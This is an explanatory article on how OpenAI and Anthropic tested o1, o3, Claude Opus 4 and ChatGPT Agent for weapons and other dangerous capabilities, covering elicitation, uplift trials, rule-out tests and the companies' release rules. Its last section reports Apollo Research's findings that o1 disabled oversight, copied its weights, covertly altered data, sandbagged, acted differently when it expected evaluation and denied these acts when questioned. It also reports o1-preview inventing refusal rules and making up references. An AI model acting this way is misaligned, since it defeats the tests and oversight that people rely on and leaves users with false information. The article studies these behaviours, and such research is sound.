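# Safety tests and release decisions for o1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

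## Reasoning models, dangerous-capability tests and the two companies' rules

Between September 2024 and July 2025, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic released AI models that could solve much harder problems in science, mathematics and programming than earlier models could. The same skill might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each company tested its models for such abilities before release and published results in a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. It then decided whether to release the model under rules it had written for itself. In autumn 2024 those rules were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or RSP.

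### How reasoning models work

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. This is intermediate text in which it works towards the answer. Earlier chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually began their answer at once. Developers teach a reasoning model to do this well through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded outputs more likely. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

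OpenAI disclosed little about its training method. A much fuller account of this kind of training came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format, and nobody graded the reasoning in between. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

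$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the AIME score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, although nobody had instructed it to write more, and they increasingly contained checks of earlier steps and changes of approach.

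Such training matters for safety tests because attackers also need to work through many steps and find out why a step failed. It also makes a model's ability harder to state as a single number. The 74% that OpenAI reported for o1 came from one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A version with extra training in programming earned 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems when OpenAI allowed it 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, when it allowed 10,000.

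### Why a test gives a lower bound

A dangerous-capability test starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which steps they would fail at without help. Testers cannot have volunteers build a pathogen, so they choose substitute tasks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic listed multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, open questions about steps towards a weapon, long virology tasks that the model does with software tools, probing by biodefence experts, and trials with human participants. The testers compare the model's score with a threshold or with human scores, and a committee or executive decides what the results mean as a whole.

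Test results depend on which version of a model is tested. The public version refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show what the model could have answered. Companies therefore also test a helpful-only model, an internal version without safety refusals, which OpenAI's earlier system cards call "pre-mitigation". Someone who bypasses the refusals or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would have something close to that version.

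Even a helpful-only model may do badly on a test because the testers have not drawn out its full ability. Elicitation means drawing out that ability with better prompts, tools, further training, or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model act in several steps. The gains can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the first team's tests, it succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team built new scaffolding, and the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in every case after several attempts.

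A test therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, since a failure may come from the limits of the set-up. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) calls the company's own test results a lower bound. OpenAI wrote that more prompting, further training, longer runs, or weeks or months of repeated use by the same person might bring out more ability. The card also describes tests by METR, a research nonprofit that examines AI systems for catastrophic risks. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market, but with adapted scaffolding it performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model had used the tools wrongly.

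There is no agreed point at which testers have done enough. Google DeepMind's researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), say testers should aim to find the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, but concede that some further improvement is always possible. This matters less for misuse by people, since testers need only do better than the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could do so in principle, and think it plausible against amateurs, but doubt that a company's testers can match a determined state. They see no comparable solution for the risk of a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out, or might deliberately do badly in the test.

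Testers also have limited time. The RSP set a target of about a month for testing and the decision that followed, whereas attackers can keep experimenting for as long as a model is available.

A high score needs careful interpretation too. It shows ability on the test, but building a working weapon also takes materials, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that experts disagreed about how much of a barrier the need for hands-on laboratory skill poses.

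### Uplift and rule-out tests

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The direct way to measure it is to give two groups the same task but let only one use the model. OpenAI did this with biology experts and students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), comparing internet access alone with internet access plus GPT-4. The study found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

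Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. If the group without the model averages 20 points out of 100 and the group with it averages 50, the uplift is 2.5 times. The figure depends heavily on the comparison group. If people average 50 points unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the model is. It also depends on what people are assumed to use in place of the model. In its RSP, Anthropic fixed this baseline at the online resources available in 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise at the start. A fixed baseline makes the cumulative increase visible even when each model is only slightly more helpful than the last.

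Trials with people are slow and expensive, so companies rely mostly on rule-out tests. These are easier than the feared real-world task, so a model that fails the test should also be unable to do the task. Similarly, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, though swimming the length easily doesn't show that she can swim the Channel. This reasoning works only if the test is in fact easier than the task and the model clearly fails it after a serious attempt at elicitation.

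Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) applies the point to biology. By then, AI models had scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, and people disagreed about whether this meant the models could soon teach a terrorist to make a deadly flu or merely that they could recite textbooks. The high score did little to settle the question, though a low one would have been reassuring.

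For the same reason, a rule-out test needs a low threshold. METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company rules, includes ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The template lets the company choose the exact threshold but places it well below the experts' score, so a score near theirs does not rule out the capability. Anthropic used two thresholds for its long virology tasks. A score under 50% counted as ruling out the ability, a score over 80% counted as evidence that the model had it, and a score in between meant more tests were needed.

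As models improve, fewer of them fail the easy tests, and more results fall in that middle range. A company's response to those results depends on its rules.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 1

OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023. It covered four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or carry out AI research. Each category had four levels. For CBRN weapons, OpenAI defined them roughly as follows.

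| Level | Ability of the model |
|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines do |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat |
| High | Gives people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough help to create a threat; or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one; or completes the whole production process without human intervention once connected to equipment |

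The line between Medium and High depends mainly on who receives the help. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts work faster adds limited risk, because they already have the knowledge and reputations to lose, while helping people with basic training would greatly increase the number who could attempt an attack. The company called its estimates of these levels speculative.

OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could develop further only those that scored High or below. OpenAI could still release a model rated High before safeguards, but it had to reduce the risk to Medium first, for example by training the model to refuse or by restricting it to trusted users, and had to tighten security against theft. The rule applied when a model reached High or when the company forecast that it would.

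An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and recommended a rating. The chief executive, or someone they appointed, made the decision and could do so without the group. The board of directors could reverse the decision.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023 and put a revised version into effect on 15 October 2024. The policy set capability thresholds, rather than rating risk as OpenAI did, and tied each threshold to a tier of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). All of Anthropic's models at the time ran under ASL-2, the baseline. The next tier, ASL-3, required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. The CBRN threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. This threshold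 was close to OpenAI's description of High risk.

The RSP required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic then had to set out the likely routes to harm, test for the abilities those routes required, try to elicit those abilities from a version without safety training, and estimate what further progress would add. If this did not make a convincing case that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic later summarised this rule when it announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying that stronger protection applied if models reached a threshold or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it.

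The two companies' rules therefore placed the burden of proof differently. A model might match experts on every multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge before anyone had finished a trial with novices. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group then had to decide whether the evidence placed the model at High, and if it found the evidence insufficient, a Medium rating allowed release. Under Anthropic's policy, the same gap in the evidence led to ASL-3. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, endorsed Anthropic's approach in *Claude 4 You*: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in."

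Anthropic's rule was stricter as written, but it did not define "sufficiently far" with a number. The first version of the policy had included a fixed safety margin. Anthropic dropped it in the 2024 revision, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, also an Anthropic employee, judged whether the company had made its case. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

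Each company adopted its rules voluntarily and applied them itself. No law at the time required either company to withhold a model because of a test result. Outside review was limited. Anthropic promised a roughly annual third-party review covering only whether it had followed its procedures, while OpenAI promised independent audits as often as its own advisory group decided. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but found it vague in several places and dependent on the company honouring its spirit. The companies could also change their rules. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

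### Release dates

- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1, together with the smaller o1-mini.
- **5 December 2024:** OpenAI releases the full o1.
- **16 April 2025:** OpenAI releases o3, a day after publishing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, together with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.
- **17 July 2025:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf.

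## o1 and OpenAI's Medium rating for weapons risk

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN weapons when it released the model in September 2024, and gave the full o1 the same rating in December. GPT-4o, its previous leading model, had a Low rating. The main dispute was whether OpenAI had good evidence that the new models were below High, the level at which its rules would have blocked an immediate release.

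### From Low to Medium

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a trial of whether GPT-4o could help people make and use biological weapons. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. It wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a company that had worked on dangerous biological agents for national security purposes. The questions covered five stages of an attack: developing the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

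OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's help fell short of the Medium level, yet its graph of the results showed a sizeable effect. Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the graph as showing that novices scored about 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o. An online commentary with the same title as the card, *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that the model clearly helped people with these tasks and that OpenAI had not said so in its text. Evidently OpenAI did not think that improving novices' written answers was enough for even a Medium rating.

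In the September card, OpenAI wrote that o1-preview could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, and that this met the company's Medium threshold. The clearest evidence came from 44 biology experts, who made 5,575 comparisons between a model's answer and a human expert's answer to the same question. A model as good as the human experts would win half the time. On accuracy, GPT-4o won 51.5% of its comparisons and o1-preview won 72.4%. On how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory, GPT-4o won 54.1% and o1-preview won 74.3%.

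GPT-4o and o1-preview scored about the same on another test, a set of multiple-choice questions about "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people in a field share but rarely publish. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, and o1-preview scored 69.1% without safety training and 66.7% with it. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported 69% for GPT-4o, taking the most common answer from 10 attempts instead of 32. These results suggest that o1-preview's advantage lay in working out and explaining a plan rather than in knowing more obscure details.

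### What a Medium rating required

A Medium rating did not require OpenAI to add any particular safeguard before release, but a High rating would have. The threshold between Medium and High therefore mattered far more in practice than the one between Low and Medium, which o1-preview had just crossed.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards anyway. For o1, it listed removing sensitive CBRN material from the training data, setting new rules on what the model should refuse, using automated classifiers to warn users or block unsafe requests, and monitoring use more closely, with suspension for people who misused the model. It described these measures as preparation for models that might reach High. A revised December card added "deliberative alignment", which OpenAI defines as training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024),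 Zvi Mowshowitz thought the measures would make misuse harder but not decisively prevent it, since a suspended user can open another account.

The Safety Advisory Group gave both models the same overall rating before and after safeguards "to err on the side of caution", so OpenAI's safeguards did not lower the overall rating. This did not affect the release, because a Medium rating permitted it. The next version of the rules dropped the Medium level and kept only High and Critical (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

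### Evidence that o1 could help experts

In the September card, OpenAI based o1-preview's CBRN rating on biology alone, on the grounds that biological weapons had the lowest barriers to entry. For the December card on o1, it added tests on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI also repeated the expert comparisons with 46 biologists. Each biologist compared a model's answer with an expert's and judged which was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out. OpenAI drew the expert answers at random from the three best that experts with internet access had given in the GPT-4o trial, and adjusted the formatting so that style would not sway the judges. OpenAI reported that o1 without safety training beat the expert answers 75% of the time on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution.

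These figures support the Medium rating well. They are also a little hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was no use to beginners, since its largest lead was in writing procedures that looked easy to follow. But the judges only read the procedures and nobody carried them out, so the 80% is an expert opinion about how the work would go.

In a smaller study, six biologists used o1 over a week to answer long questions about biological threats. All six said it was significantly more useful than the internet alone and sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online. It also got some details wrong. OpenAI had described the study as measuring how well experts perform with and without the model, but it published only survey results, which do not show how much the model improved the experts' answers.

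OpenAI also graded the models' own answers to the five-stage questions. The o1 models did well on the four practical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on developing the idea. The grader was o1-preview without safety training, and OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's judgement. Using a model as the grader makes it practical to grade hundreds of answers, but a grader from the same family as the models being tested might share some of their mistakes.

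The High level could also apply if a model enabled an expert to develop a new kind of weapon. To test for this, OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security in the life sciences. They devised scenarios, worked through them with a version of o1 that had no safety training, and rated its help against the framework's levels. Of 34 scenarios, they rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. According to OpenAI's summary of their view, o1 could pull together published literature on modifying threats and creating new ones, but gave no significant help in designing new and workable threats beyond what existing resources offered. This is fairly direct evidence on that part of the High definition, because experts of the kind it describes tried the task with the model. But it depends on their judgement of what would be workable and on how hard they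 tried to get useful help from the model.

OpenAI also tested models on computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, including finding a published virus genome in a database and ordering DNA from a supplier. o1 found the genome in 83% of attempts with one set of software tools and in 17% with another, and never ordered the DNA. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, ordered it every time when it had a web browser. o1-preview found the genome every time with safety training and never without it. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work, but the results varied so much with the tools and the model version that the failures may have come from poor elicitation.

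### Nuclear and radiological weapons

To test o1 on nuclear and radiological weapons, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine specialists from industry and government. OpenAI trained them on the four risk levels and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz. The specialists then held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no safety refusals, trying to get help with steps towards a weapon. The final ratings were Low for 32 conversations and Medium for 10.

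The specialists initially rated four conversations High. OpenAI sent these conversations to additional experts, who lowered the ratings to Medium or Low. A second opinion makes sense for such a serious rating, but OpenAI required one only for ratings of High or above, so a conversation wrongly rated Low would not automatically get one.

The model also answered two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to weapons proliferation, o1 scored 20 percentage points above GPT-4o. On 87 harder questions, some of which required tacit knowledge, it scored 70%. OpenAI cited no human scores for either set, so it is hard to tell what level of expertise these results correspond to.

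The released version of o1 was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, and a safety-trained version refused every prompt that the specialists had rated Medium or High. OpenAI gave it a Low rating for this area. The safeguards lowered this rating but not the overall CBRN rating.

A more basic limit was that OpenAI used no classified information, and much of what matters about building a nuclear weapon is classified. OpenAI wrote that this restricted its ability to assess certain steps and that a comprehensive test would need the US Department of Energy. The Low rating therefore applies only to the parts of the problem that a private company could examine. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI had plenty of questions it could ask, but it had not yet published a test of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

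### The claim about laboratory skill

In its September card, OpenAI said it stopped at Medium because non-experts could not use the models to create a biological threat, as doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." The December card repeats this explanation word for word.

The first part of this reasoning is plausible. Growing and handling a pathogen takes physical technique, and procedures often fail for reasons that no written protocol mentions. A chatbot also cannot do the lab work itself. But the framework's definition of High required only that a model give a person with basic training enough help to create a threat, and a model might do that by teaching. It could explain a technique, ask what went wrong and suggest what to try next, as a supervisor does with a new student. OpenAI therefore needed to show that o1 could not coach such a person well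 enough to succeed.

The most direct check would have been an uplift trial in which novices did a harmless laboratory task. In September OpenAI wrote that it was developing laboratory tests with the Bioscience Division of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It had no results to report yet, and used written tests as an early indicator of how models would do on important laboratory tasks.

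### Righetti's critique of the September tests

In October 2024, Righetti examined whether those written tests worked as rule-out tests. For each, he asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

He found that ProtocolQA was easy enough. It is multiple choice, so the correct answer is always among the options, and the model does not have to detect that something has gone wrong, as a person at the bench does. A model that did badly on such questions would probably give poor guidance in the laboratory.

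But the final o1-preview model scored 81%, as OpenAI noted in the text. The chart showed 73.1%, the score of a near-final version with safety training. OpenAI did not mention that human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, which put the final model ahead by about two of the 108 questions. Only a poor score could have ruled out a High level of ability, and the model had at least matched the experts. The result also did not show that o1-preview had that ability, since finding a planted error on paper is much easier than rescuing a real experiment.

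The tacit-knowledge questions looked harder, and Righetti thought a clear failure on them could be decent evidence for OpenAI's claim. But he could not tell whether o1-preview had failed, because OpenAI had not reported how experts scored. He also noted that hard multiple-choice tests often contain disputed or mistaken answers, so a score near 70% might be close to what a good expert could achieve.

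On Cloning Scenarios, a test about planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, the version of o1-preview without safety training scored 39.4%, while human experts scored about 60% and random guessing would give 20%. But this test may well be harder than the task that worried OpenAI. Its creators designed it to find out whether models could assist professional biologists, who typically needed specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question. Some weapons would require simpler cloning or none, so a model could fail this test and still be good at coaching someone through laboratory work. Righetti also wondered about the measurement, because four of the five model versions, including GPT-4o, had exactly the same score.

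| September test | Easier than coaching a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | No: 81%, against about 79% for experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Plausibly | Unknown: OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios | Doubtful | Yes, in the set-up OpenAI used |

All three tests also measured the model alone, although the threat was a person working with a model. Righetti pointed out that in the September card, GPT-4o by itself scored around 0% on some of the long questions about biological threats. Yet in the August trial, GPT-4o had raised novices' scores on apparently similar questions by tens of percentage points. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it had not, a model's own score could greatly understate how useful the model is to someone who can ask follow-up questions, check answers and break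 a problem into parts.

Better tools might also help. o1-preview had no DNA software for the cloning questions, although a US government pilot study that supplied such tools found no clear effect on this test. Righetti suggested that companies could allow for later improvements by forecasting them. Anthropic had done so for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that the model would reach at least one of its CBRN warning levels within three months as techniques improved.

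He thought the published tests could not settle whether o1-preview was High, and he doubted that OpenAI could settle it either. He praised the company for publishing enough detail to make such criticism possible. He also disclosed that his employer had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI's rules did not require proof that a model was below High, so the weakness he identified did not violate them.

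### The harder tests in December

OpenAI addressed several of these points in the December card. It dropped Cloning Scenarios from its list of main tests and made the ProtocolQA questions open-ended, so the model had to work out the correction itself. It also added other troubleshooting tests and gave expert scores for the tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI reported the following results for o1.

| December test | Format | o1's result | Human comparison |
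|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions with short written answers | 8 points above GPT-4o | Below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (57%) |
| BioLP-Bench | Short written answers about errors in laboratory protocols | 33–34% | Slightly below the expert average (38.4%) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions, some using images | 59%, or 18 points above GPT-4o | None cited |
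| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | Above GPT-4o | Above the median expert (57%), below the expert consensus (80%) |
| Tacit-knowledge brainstorm | 50 open-ended questions from virologists' and molecular biologists' own careers | At least 11 points above GPT-4o | None cited |

Open-ended ProtocolQA was the best reply to Righetti. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to answer the new questions. Each question described a procedure with a serious error and the result of following it, and the task was to explain how to fix the problem. This is closer to what a laboratory coach does than choosing from a list. It is probably still easier than coaching, because the question clearly describes what happened, while a novice may not know what to describe. Every model scored below the median expert, which revealed a gap between o1 and experienced scientists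 that the multiple-choice format had hidden.

That gap may not have been large enough to rule out the danger. A model can be less capable than a median PhD scientist and still usefully coach somebody who has taken one biology course. The open-ended scores also came from a single attempt at each question, while a novice could ask for several suggestions and try them in turn. To rule out the danger, OpenAI would have needed some idea of how low a score had to be before the model's advice stopped being useful, but it didn't specify a level.

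BioLP-Bench was less reassuring. o1 scored only about four or five points below the expert average, and o1-preview, at 36%, was even closer. The benchmark's creator has said that his "experts" were graduate students because he could not afford more senior scientists. He also found that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ widely on his own test. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-Bench, while an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7.1%. He thought this suggested that the tests might not measure what people think they do. Righetti replied that BioLP-Bench might just be harder. That could explain the lower scores, but not why GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on BioLP-Bench when they were only five points apart on ProtocolQA.

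The new baselines for tacit knowledge did not help OpenAI's case. If the question set had not changed since September, GPT-4o's score of 66.7% was already above the median expert's 57%, yet OpenAI had rated it Low. Either a lack of tacit knowledge is not what holds novices back, or OpenAI had underestimated GPT-4o. The models did fall short of the expert consensus score of 80%, but a would-be attacker who could consult the equivalent of an above-average specialist at any time would already have considerable help.

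None of the December tests had people do laboratory work. The card's chemical and biological section contained no result from the work with Los Alamos, and results from laboratory trials with novices came only later. OpenAI had considerably improved its written evidence, which now included a test on which o1 did measurably worse than experienced scientists, but this was still indirect evidence for a claim about hands-on skill. Based on the published results, Medium was a reasonable estimate of o1's risk level, though OpenAI had not ruled out High.

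### Tests on near-final versions

Another weakness was that the scores came from a different version of o1 than the one OpenAI released. Developers save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and often continue training after dangerous-capability tests have begun. When OpenAI first published the December card, it included only one sentence about this, which described the tested o1 as "near-final".

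Readers first noticed something odd when o1 sometimes did worse than o1-preview. On university-level hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. In exchanges collected by Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. Mowshowitz quoted the explanation that models were improving too quickly for the system cards to keep up, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its ability.

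Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse. He argued that if the tests were meant to show that o1 was safe to release, they should have used the version OpenAI was releasing. He also asked whether anyone had tested o1 pro, which spends more computing power on each answer. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card, which listed two checkpoints, neither of them o1 pro. OpenAI had tested refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and safety of the chain of thought on the version released on 5 December. It had run the dangerous-capability tests on the near-final version, which the outside experts had also probed. METR had also worked with an earlier checkpoint. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the tests that determined the risk rating had not been run on the released model, but wrong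 to suppose that OpenAI had tested almost nothing on it.

OpenAI said it had decided that its earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the changes after the near-final checkpoint were small improvements in following instructions and formatting answers.

This has some merit. A model acquires most of its knowledge of biology in the long first stage of training, and a little extra training in following instructions should not teach it virology. Testing also takes time, especially with dozens of experts, so requiring a full new round after every small change would make release very slow.

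OpenAI's figures nevertheless show that late changes can matter. Between the near-final and final versions of o1-preview, the ProtocolQA score rose from 73.1% to 81%, from below the experts' score to slightly above it. OpenAI reported a larger gain on high-school-level hacking challenges, from 26.7% to 43%. When o1 did worse than o1-preview on hacking in December, OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview's better instruction-following. Instruction-following was one of the two things OpenAI said it had improved in o1 after the tests. A model can score higher without gaining new knowledge if it uses its tools correctly or completes every part of an answer.

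Testing the version without safety training does not fully solve the problem. It worked for o1-preview's hacking scores, where the final public model roughly matched the earlier version. But on ProtocolQA the final model scored 81%, up from 74.5% for the earlier version. A similar rise on BioLP-Bench would have taken o1 from 34% to about 42%, past the expert average, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether that had happened.

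Despite the mismatch, o1 probably did not warrant a High rating. Mowshowitz thought it might deserve Medium ratings in more categories than OpenAI had given it, but he would have been surprised if it were High in any. He worried that the same combination of weak elicitation and outdated checkpoints could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

OpenAI had meanwhile launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the revised card expressly did not cover. OpenAI did better with its next reasoning model. Its *o3-mini System Card* (2025) named the checkpoints and stated which tests used each. OpenAI ran every test on the model it released, except for the outside experts' probing and two persuasion studies with people, which used a near-final version.

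## Apollo Research's tests for scheming

OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, early access to o1 to examine whether the model could work against its developers or users. Apollo published its findings in December 2024 in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. OpenAI summarised the o1 results in the model's system card.

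Apollo defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share. Scheming is "in-context" when the model takes its goal from its instructions and learns from its surroundings that other people want something different. Apollo therefore gave o1 a goal and watched what it did when the goal met opposition, rather than searching for secret goals o1 had picked up in training.

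### How the scenarios worked

Each scenario began with a developer prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompt gave o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal strongly. o1 then had to carry out a task by itself on a command line, where it could read files and run programs. While working, it found unambiguous evidence that its developer or user wanted something else.

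At that point o1 could switch to the intended goal or pursue its original goal, either openly or covertly. Only covert pursuit counted as scheming. Apollo designed the scenarios so that scheming was the best way to achieve the original goal.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario about public transport. The prompt tells the model to make transport more efficient and adds that nothing else matters. While working, the model finds out that its developers have a contradictory goal, and that it could disable a mechanism they use to oversee it. The model has schemed if it quietly disables the mechanism and carries on, but not if it changes course or openly refuses to. Apollo also confronted models about what they had done, in "follow-up interviews".

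Other scenarios gave o1 a chance to copy its weights over those of the model due to replace it, or to alter figures in a simple data-processing task. Apollo ran some of them again with a goal but without the instruction to pursue it strongly. OpenAI's card gives these rates:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | Under 1% |
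| Tried to copy itself | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Removing the strong instruction eliminated about two-thirds of the data manipulation and most of the attempts to disable oversight. In another test, Apollo led o1 to expect either an evaluation or a deployment with little oversight. In 37% of scenarios, o1 pursued the developer's goal when it expected an evaluation and its own goal when it expected deployment. OpenAI did not report a rate for this test without the strong instruction.

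OpenAI also wrote that o1 denied its actions or made up an explanation in 99% of cases when Apollo confronted it. This figure covers only runs in which o1 had already schemed. In the card's table, the rate was 99% after o1 had altered data, 98% after it had tried to disable oversight and 100% after it had tried to copy itself. In the data task, o1 therefore altered the data and then hid this in about 19% of all runs.

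Without the strong instruction, o1 still gave a false account in 95% of the runs in which it had altered data. The rate after attempts to disable oversight was 80%, but this is based on too few attempts to be reliable. o1-preview altered data more often than o1 but hid it in only 71% of cases, and it never hid an attempt to disable oversight or copy itself.

Apollo tested six models and concluded that five were capable of in-context scheming: o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A summary of the study, *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, describes o1 as generally the most prone to scheming and GPT-4o as the least. The four models other than o1 that were capable of scheming were not reasoning models, so the ability did not come only from the new training used for reasoning models.

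One of Apollo's tests checked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. This bears directly on the weapons results, because a model that sandbagged on a rule-out test for biology would look safer than it was. Apollo gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. Summerfield and colleagues report that the model scored lower than it did without this warning and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

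### What Apollo could not see

Apollo had no access to o1's chain of thought, so it prompted o1 to write short summaries of its reasoning. Apollo could see that o1 had changed a figure, but could not check whether o1 had decided to deceive, misread the task, or recognised the test and played along. The summaries were weak evidence, since they came from the same model that gave false accounts in nearly every interview. For other models, Apollo could publish excerpts from the reasoning itself, and it thought these generally made the scheming very clear.

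OpenAI, which could read the hidden reasoning, used GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's chains of thought and answers to about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. In about half of these cases, o1-preview imagined a rule against answering and left information out. In about a quarter, it made something up, usually a reference to an article or book, although its chain of thought suggested that it knew the reference was not real. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

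GPT-4o had been 92% accurate on a small set of known examples, so it may have missed some deception. The prompts also weren't designed to create a conflict between goals. OpenAI's check is better than Apollo's tests for judging how often o1 misleads someone in an ordinary conversation, but it is a poor guide to what o1 does when working alone towards a goal.

### The dispute over what the tests meant

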